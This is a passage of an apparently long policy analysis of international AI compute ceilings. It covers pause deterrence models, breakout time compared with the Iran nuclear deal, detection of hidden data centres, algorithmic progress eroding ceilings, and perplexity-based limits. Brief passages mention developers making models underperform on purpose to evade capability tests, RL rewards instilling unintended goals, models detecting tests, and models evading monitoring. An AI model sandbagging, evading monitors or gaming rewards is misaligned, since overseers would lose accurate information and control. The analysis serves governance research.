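A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. With a window of 12 months, m has to be at least 0.032.

Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause compared with a race, and in Gan's model monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, where m is the monitoring rate. Neither country will therefore accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that rate, monitoring can deter cheating only if the window is at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or about 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to this length at month 18.9 of the pause. After that, the monitoring needed to deter a breach would reduce each country's payoff by more than the agreement adds.

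The table shows how the last workable date changes with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Installed compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
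| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

With monitoring at half the cost, the end of the pause sets the limit of 31.8 months. After that, the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up.

In the last row, the follower is still six months behind but relies entirely on its own research, which doesn't slow down as the gap closes. At the start of the pause, it catches up in 4.4 months, so deterrence takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. Halving the cost of monitoring would make an agreement possible at first. Ceilings that let the follower's total compute converge on the leader's have the drawback of leaving the leader less time to respond.

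### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The cost of monitoring and the catastrophe risks in the game are also assumptions, and they matter a great deal. Gan shows this by replacing the assumed risks with those from the paper's simulation, where the chance of catastrophe is 80% with a race and 2.3% with a full 36-month pause. A race is then so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower overtake it than restart. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from breaking the pause. After 6.1 months of safety research, the threat to restart becomes credible, and the pause can hold from then until month 10.4.

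In a milder version, where racing carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the start but cooperation is worth less, and the pause can hold for only a few days. The window eventually closes in all these versions, but the date it closes has little meaning outside the example.

The model's standard for deterrence is also low. In the main example, a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time is enough to deter cheating, so a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would take a monitoring rate of about 0.19, more than three times what either country would pay for. If a successful breach could produce a model that nobody can control, a treaty has to aim for much closer to certain detection.

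The model treats overtaking the leader's frozen frontier as decisive in itself. But if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the leader still reaches the final milestone first, because the follower has nobody to copy once it is ahead. A government that cared only about finishing first would therefore have less to fear from a breach than the example implies.

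### Why the unit of the ceiling matters

Gan studies a pause and does not compare ceilings, so applying the model to the level of a compute cap is an inference. The most useful part here is the link between installed chips and the response window, because each new chip shortens the time a cheater would need. A ceiling on single training runs still lets parties install more chips for customers, while a ceiling on installed compute slows or stops that growth.

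By Gan's equations, if installed compute stayed at its starting level and nothing else changed, the follower would need about 15 months to catch up, whenever it started. If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, it would take about three and a half years, longer than the pause, for the catch-up time to fall to the critical window.

The same equations show how much headroom a ceiling on installed compute could allow. The table gives the time a follower six months behind would need to catch up once the parties have filled the headroom.

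| Ceiling on installed compute | Gan's main follower | Follower with the leader's compute |
|---|---|---|
| At the level when the pause begins | 15.1 months | 5.1 months |
| 2 times that level | 12.6 months | 3.6 months |
| 4 times | 10.4 months | 2.5 months |
| 10 times | 7.8 months | 1.6 months |

Against the main follower, the window for answering a breach stays above the critical 6.89 months until compute has grown about 14 times. The leader could cheat too. If its breach became decisive after the progress it would originally have made in 12 months at full speed, compute could grow only about six times before the window became too short. Against a follower with equal compute, the window is below 6.89 months from the start. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months, and the parties could roughly double their compute but not quadruple it.

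The parties can therefore still respond to a breach in time with some headroom in total chips if one of them is well behind in hardware, but with very little headroom if they are nearly equal.

These times are for a research programme that has to find better methods as it goes. A party that already has the methods only needs to carry out the forbidden run, which can be much quicker. If the danger level were 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, Colossus 2 could reach it in about 96 days at 40% of its peak speed. If the site's capacity doubled every six months, which no ceiling on single runs would prevent, the same run would take 24 days after one year and six days after two.

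Lowering the ceiling on single runs adds little time to respond to a breach. A developer that had lawfully trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, and could continue from where it stopped, would need another 77 days on Colossus 2 to reach the danger level. If the ceiling were 10²⁴, the developer would have to start almost from scratch, which would take only 19 days longer.

The ceiling on runs matters more for its effect on what the legal models can do, since stronger models speed up the research that leads to dangerous ones. Gan's scenario begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, with the halfway point at about 15. Parties that paused at the halfway point would be three months from the end, and after another year of compute growth they would be about a month and a half from it. In Gan's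 example the pause comes at the very beginning of this period, whereas under Plan A it would come at about the level of top human experts. A ceiling just below the danger level could therefore leave almost no time to respond, even if every legal model were safe.

### Breakout time and the Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal based its limits on Iran's breakout time, which is how long Iran would take to gather enough fissile material for one weapon if it broke its commitments. According to the Obama White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon*, the deal lengthened this from two or three months to at least 12 months.

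Breakout time depends on how much material a country already has and how fast it can make more, and the deal limited both. The Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021) reports that Iran could install up to 6,104 centrifuges of its oldest type and use up to 5,060 of them for enrichment. It could hold no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium and could not enrich above 3.67%. In a compute agreement, installed chips would correspond to the centrifuges, and the best legal models and training methods would correspond to the stockpile.

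Iran could also have come much closer to a bomb without breaking the deal, because its long-term plan allowed its enrichment capacity to grow from the ninth year to the thirteenth. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) assessed that this growth would cut breakout time to four months by year 13, two months less than it had estimated a year earlier. Compute growth during Gan's pause has the same effect, but negotiators had agreed to the schedule for Iran's growth.

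One proposal for an AI pause copies this design. It would set the permitted level of AI so that a skilled team with ample resources would still need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. The margin is meant to leave the other parties at least a year even if the estimate is badly wrong. Negotiators could meet the target in different ways, such as allowing stronger models but fewer chips. If existing models were already too close to dangerous capabilities, the parties would have to destroy the weights of the best ones.

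In Gan's scenario, the full course of development takes 18 months at full speed, so a two-year standard would not be met even at the start if compute kept growing. Freezing installed compute at its starting level would lengthen development to about 32 months, which would meet the standard without destroying any model. At least in this scenario, limiting chips is a practical way to lengthen breakout time.

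A breakout-time standard addresses the right quantity. Unlike a single FLOP figure, it shows that the limits on runs and on chips depend on each other. But breakout time is hard to calculate for AI. Nuclear scientists know roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, and inspectors can count centrifuges and measure their output. With AI, nobody knows how much compute is dangerous, and the rate of progress depends on algorithms that rivals keep secret. A party could therefore dispute any estimate that required it to give something up. Breakout time is better suited to comparing proposed ceilings under several assumptions than to serving as the legal limit.

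Destroying models is a weak way to lengthen the response window, since a rival can't be sure that no copy survives. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that ordinary training leaves many copies of a model's weights, and that even the largest open models' weights take up only about a terabyte. The window therefore effectively closes when a dangerous model finishes training, because rivals can no longer be sure of removing it.

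Removing the chips would be far more effective. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. The plan doesn't go this far, so that people can keep using existing AI. Parties would instead have 120 days to move all but the smallest groups of chips into declared facilities, where they would be easier to watch and disable. Inspectors might have to be able to reach these facilities within 12 hours from an international airport.

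A party that can stop a training run by cutting its power doesn't have to win a race after discovering it, as it would if it relied on Gan's threat to restart. If the host government refuses, the others may have to use sanctions or force. Barnett warns that leaders might be unwilling to commit to force, although leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably enforce the agreement on others.

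The history of the Iran deal shows how much a breakout standard depends on inspectors. After the United States withdrew in 2018, Iran gradually exceeded the deal's limits, and by December 2020 its breakout time had fallen to three or four months, according to the Arms Control Association. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then shut inspectors out of them. The Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026) reported in February that the International Atomic Energy Agency could not establish the size or location of Iran's enriched uranium stockpile. Before the attacks, Iran had 972 pounds of uranium enriched to 60%, possibly enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The agency would normally check such material every month. The agency still had no access to the bombed sites in June 2026, according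 to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026).

Without access, nobody can calculate breakout time with any confidence. A compute agreement should therefore treat a refusal to admit inspectors as the possible start of a breach and require a response then, without waiting for proof of a forbidden run.

### How the ceiling's level affects detection

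A cheater could also use undeclared chips, and the size of the hidden site it would need depends on the ceiling. MIRI estimates that 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and the table extends this figure to larger sites and higher ceilings.

| Hidden H100s | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years | 32 years |
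| 10,000 | 1 day | 12 days | 4 months | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 1 day | 12 days | 4 months |

To exceed the ceiling within nine months, a cheater would need about 43 chips if the ceiling were 10²⁴ and about 43,000 if it were 10²⁷. The smaller number would be much easier to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that data centres are recognisable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large water-cooled plant, which looks out of place on a small building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

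Their threshold for reliable detection, about 10,000 H100s, is based largely on a single image classifier, which found every data centre above ten megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. They also warn that a state trying to conceal a site might hide between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. With 100,000, it could break even a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP in four months. Public data link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and they expect that around a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

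Raising the ceiling to a level that inspectors can enforce doesn't change what a hidden site can do. If the danger level is 10²⁷, a secret site with 1,000 chips could break a ceiling of 10²⁴ in 12 days and would still be 32 years away from a dangerous model. Raising the ceiling to 10²⁷ would make the site's work legal without making anyone safer. If the danger level is close to 10²⁴, small sites are dangerous, and inspectors have to look for them whatever the ceiling is. Small undetected breaches are still harmful, because they give each party a reason to suspect the other and perhaps to cheat as well. This is a reason to invest in tracking chips, but only a weak reason to raise the ceiling.

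A low ceiling is easier to check at declared sites. If the largest legal run is tiny compared with what the site can do, inspectors only have to recognise that large-scale training is under way. With a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, they have to measure a lawful run and make sure it stops before passing the limit. Colossus 2 could exceed that ceiling by half in about ten days, so monthly inspections would be too infrequent.

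Negotiators should therefore test a proposed ceiling against both routes and plan for the faster one. A hidden site with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would take about four years to reach a danger level of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, while Colossus 2 would take just over three months. On these figures, openly held chips are the more urgent problem. Inspectors would need continuous access to the largest declared sites, and the parties would need to agree beforehand who may order a shutdown and how quickly the host must obey.

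## Revising the ceiling as algorithms improve

A ceiling in FLOP counts arithmetic, and developers get more capability from the same arithmetic every year. The danger level therefore falls towards a fixed ceiling and eventually passes it, even if every party complies. If the danger level starts at M times the ceiling, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the margin lasts

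ln M / ln r years.

A tenfold margin lasts about 2.1 years if r is 3, and one year if r is 10.

### How fast the danger level falls

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, published before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Some newer estimates are much higher. Barnett's *The Closing Window* gives a range of 3 to 60, and at the high end a treaty's ceiling would stay safe for much less time.

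| Danger level at signing, relative to the ceiling | r = 3 | r = 10 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 1.5 years | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10 times | 2.1 years | 1 year | 7 months |
| 100 times | 4.2 years | 2 years | 13 months |
| 5,000 times | 7.8 years | 3.7 years | 2.1 years |

The first row is for a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP and the last is for MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, both with an assumed danger level of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

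Recent evidence suggests progress has sped up since the period Ho and colleagues studied, but it doesn't give a new value for r. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for good results. The index also rises when developers use more compute, so only part of the acceleration comes from better algorithms.

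Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, so within roughly a year another company built stronger models with less than a fifth of the compute. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so some of that gap is a difference between the two companies rather than progress over time. Even so, a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP would have allowed training runs at least ten times larger than these.

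McCandlish expects progress to accelerate further as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. A negotiator who plans on a threefold rate is therefore relying on the lowest figure in the range.

### How much compute it takes to find a better algorithm

A ceiling might slow this process down, because researchers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) tested this idea on past innovations. The study lists 36 improvements to pre-training that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used, including those carried over from earlier models in the same families. Both were among the best open models of their time, and their developers published unusually full accounts of their training.

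For each innovation, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train every model in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware. The transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, which is 1/25,000 of MIRI's ceiling for one run. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. These were mostly faster ways to do the same mathematics, so researchers could check the result without training a whole model. Some needed a lot of hardware for a short time. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading training across many chips, needed about as much computing speed as 50 H100s.

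Barnett then counted how many innovations would have fitted under various caps. A cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have excluded only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. MIRI's draft agreement lets people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities, so researchers could have made at least half of these discoveries on unmonitored chips.

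The count could be wrong in either direction. Papers leave out failed experiments and often the later work of showing that a method works at large scale, so development took more compute than the count shows. But these researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Under a cap, they would have run smaller experiments, abandoned weak ideas sooner and looked for methods that take little compute to test. The study also leaves out the private work of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and all of post-training, where many recent gains have come from.

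A treaty ceiling would probably exclude even fewer innovations than the study suggests, because Barnett compares each cap with the total compute for all of a paper's experiments, while most published proposals limit only the compute used in each run.

However, among innovations that took more than negligible compute, the FLOP used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4), faster than chips became cheaper. If that continues, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a tight limit on researchers' total compute could start to slow them. Barnett still concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

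The parties therefore have to either lower the ceiling as algorithms improve or restrict the research that improves them. MIRI's draft includes research restrictions, and *The Closing Window* argues that governments would probably need some such restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. Inspectors could keep track of the fairly small number of people able to advance the frontier and interview them regularly. This would be much less effective against a secret state programme, or once AI systems do the research. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's most recent models.

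Lowering the ceiling doesn't help with chips that nobody monitors. Sixteen undeclared H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. If the danger level falls to that amount, the parties would have to search for much smaller clusters.

### Falling costs and the number of possible violators

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma 2026), models how falling costs affect efforts to limit who acquires a dangerous capability. Each actor weighs the value of the capability against the cost of acquiring it. Once a frontier developer has demonstrated the capability, the cost of reproducing it falls as hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth having, and the gap widens between the number who want it and the number the authorities will tolerate. Controls can therefore weaken even if governments don't change their policy.

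A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs roughly $1 million, so a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $5 billion at the same price per operation. Three years later, training an equally capable model would cost about $185 million if r is 3 and $5 million if r is 10, even if chips got no cheaper. Thousands of organisations could afford a $5 million run, whereas only a few states and companies could afford one at $5 billion.

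Sytsma concludes that export controls and similar tools give governments a limited amount of time. Governments can extend it if they choose enforcement methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. Tracking chips as they leave the factory is probably such a method, because there are few factories, whereas inspecting every possible buyer is not. Sytsma would use the time to build defences around the scarce inputs needed to turn an AI capability into actual harm. This works better for biological weapons, whose materials a government can control, than for a model that escapes human control, where a comparable input is hard to name.

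### Who can block a revision

A fixed ceiling loosens as algorithms improve, so a party that wants a looser agreement only has to block changes to the number. The rule that applies when the parties fail to agree therefore matters more than the quality of the evidence they discuss.

| Rule | If nobody acts | Who can block a lower ceiling | Headroom already granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled decline | The ceiling falls | Nobody, once the treaty is in force | Shrinks on known dates |
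| Expert body, with every party's consent | The ceiling stays and loosens | Any party | Stays until its holder gives it up |
| Expert body, unless the parties jointly object | The body's proposal takes effect | Only all the parties together | The body can withdraw it |
| Capability trigger | The ceiling stays until a model passes the test | A party that hides or disputes the result | Stays whole, then goes all at once |
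| Expiry | The ceiling disappears | Any party that refuses to renew | Becomes unlimited |

**A scheduled decline** divides the ceiling by a fixed factor s each year. The margin then changes by a factor of s/r a year, so it stays constant if the negotiators guessed r correctly. If they set s to 3 and r is actually 10, a tenfold margin lasts 1.9 years, compared with one year under a fixed ceiling. If they set s to 10 and r is actually 3, the margin grows from 10 to about 111 after two years, and the world gives up a good deal of safe AI. The parties should probably start with the faster schedule and let an expert body slow it down, because they can reverse an unnecessary cut but can't reverse the creation of a dangerous model.

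Lowering the ceiling takes away less headroom if a party's algorithms are also improving. Suppose the ceiling is 10²⁷ FLOP and a party's largest run takes 5 × 10²⁶. A schedule that lowers the ceiling tenfold a year would bring it below that run in under four months. But if the party's algorithms also improve tenfold a year, the compute it needs to train an equally capable model falls as fast as the ceiling, so it keeps the same headroom in capability. A party whose algorithms improve more slowly would lose headroom, and would probably demand a slower schedule or access to the leader's methods.

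An expert body could revise the ceiling as evidence comes in. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines this and other ways to change a training ceiling, but focuses mainly on raising it once AI development becomes safer. None of the treaties it surveys, which include START, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, states what would show that its purpose had been achieved. They mostly specify how a dissatisfied party can leave.

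Finke proposes that a new organisation suggest conditions for relaxing the limit, which the parties could accept or refuse. Governments may weigh unemployment against extinction differently, or be more or less cautious, so they might not join if the organisation could overrule them. The organisation could also judge narrower questions, such as whether a capable model withstands attempts to make it produce harmful output. Even these judgments can be wrong. In one case Finke describes, testers spent a combined 3,000 hours and none got harmful output in all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

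Requiring every party's consent sensibly guards against raising the ceiling too early, but applying the same rule to lowering it gives a veto to whichever party gains most from delay. The treaty could require everyone's consent for an increase but let a reduction take effect unless the parties jointly reject it. The WTO uses the second rule to adopt rulings in trade disputes. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets a two-thirds majority speed up agreed reductions, provided it includes majorities of both the developed and the developing countries, and the result binds everyone. A body for compute would have to work faster than either, because if r is 10, waiting a year for the next meeting uses up a tenfold margin.

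Any rule that lowers the ceiling must also cover runs already under way. If r is 10 and a party may finish a nine-month run under the old ceiling, the danger level falls by a factor of 5.6 before the run ends. Each run should therefore be subject to the ceiling in force on the day it ends, which developers would know in advance under a schedule.

**A capability trigger** lowers the ceiling when tests show that models have reached an agreed level. AI Futures Project suggests something similar for its compute shares: a regulator would measure the capabilities of companies' internal models and adjust the shares to match. A company could make its models underperform on purpose, but the group thinks auditors would probably catch this by training the models further on the tested tasks and searching the company's research for signs of it.

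Tests can be very imprecise even when they are run honestly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of the programming tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could hardly put an upper limit on its ability. If a treaty lowered the ceiling once models could complete 24-hour tasks, the parties could have argued either way about whether Claude Opus 4.6 had reached that threshold. A trigger like this also gives developers a reason to start their largest training runs just before the lower ceiling takes effect.

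Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls for American law to set speed limits on AI that improves itself. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a company would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait. The authorities could also halt training if a model reached a given capability without matching safeguards, and companies could not block either decision. No such regulator exists between the United States and China, so the treaty would have to create one or specify in advance what happens when models become more capable.

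**Expiry** forces the parties to reconsider, but it leaves no ceiling if they can't agree. Finke recommends a five-year term with a possible two-year extension, and would let a party withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Five years is far too long for a fixed ceiling, because the compute needed for a given capability would fall 243-fold in that time if r is 3, and 100,000-fold if r is 10. A five-year term could still suit the agreement as a whole if the ceiling fell on a schedule during the term. Finke also warns that developers who expect the limit to lapse will spend its last months preparing to expand.

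The four-month notice period matches the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. Finke recommends a withdrawal clause only because a country outside the agreement could suddenly acquire enough chips to catch up. But a party that leaves may already have the data centres. Once the notice period ended, a site like Colossus 2 could perform 5 × 10²⁷ operations in 96 days, so the remaining parties would have about seven months from the notice to respond.

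### Limiting perplexity instead of compute

A limit on what training produces, rather than on its inputs, would automatically tighten as algorithms improved. OpenAI proposed such a limit in November 2026. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that companies should agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Its natural logarithm, log-perplexity, is the cross-entropy loss in the scaling laws. A perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss.

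OpenAI measures log-perplexity on its own internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The company's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, these scores correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so anyone setting a perplexity limit would still have to start by guessing which level is dangerous.

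In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits would change as safety techniques and human abilities improve. To go beyond each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. The test for passing the first threshold would be whether people can still monitor the models. Altman and Brockman call perplexity the closest approximation to a model's IQ and would use it alongside other evaluations. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that OpenAI has set no first limit or date.

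In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures in reply. He values loss as a research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. Its main defect as a limit is that it ignores reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the comparison for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

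| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's score would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed nearly everything the company achieved in that time. Pre-training has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so such a limit would have more effect now than it would have had in 2024.

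Kaplan also expects a limit on pre-training to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A badly designed reward can train a model to maximise its score or pursue goals its developers didn't intend. Larger models showed less misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's automated tests, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, which suggests that limiting pre-training might even make models less safe. Kaplan admits that this is hard to interpret, because models can increasingly detect tests.

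Companies could also manipulate the measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this, but they might struggle with a company that changed how it splits text into tokens or trained its models to do something other than predict the next one. Larsen and colleagues are less worried about comparing companies, because a third party could make a shared test set.

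Their other concern applies equally to a FLOP ceiling that falls on schedule. Developers keep finding better algorithms but can't use them at full scale, so unused progress builds up. If r is 10 and the ceiling has fallen tenfold a year for two years, a party that returns to the original ceiling gets the effect of a hundred times as much compute. A breach therefore becomes more dangerous the longer the agreement lasts, and growth in installed chips adds to the danger. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to the same problem in Anthropic's reply, since companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

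Larsen and colleagues nevertheless support a perplexity limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, and would prefer one that also restricts research on pre-training algorithms. They see the fact that it doesn't cover reinforcement learning as a reason to add further limits. Kaplan would rather combine several measures: capability scores after all training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, evidence of how much AI speeds up research, auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a new model is used to help build its successor.

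Limits on FLOP and perplexity partly cover each other's gaps. A FLOP ceiling that counts post-training limits the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and a perplexity limit restricts the gains from better pre-training algorithms. Neither restricts the gains from better reinforcement learning algorithms, so the parties would still need capability tests.

Perplexity might be most useful for deciding how fast a FLOP ceiling should fall. Inspectors could compare the perplexity of lawful runs of the same size from one year to the next. Under the simple scaling law with an exponent of 0.05, a 5% lower loss at the same compute is equivalent to using about 2.8 times as much compute. A 1% error in measuring the loss changes that estimate by about a fifth, which is small compared with the present range of estimates, 3 to 60. Since a party could hold back its best methods, the comparison would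 give only a minimum rate at which the ceiling should fall.
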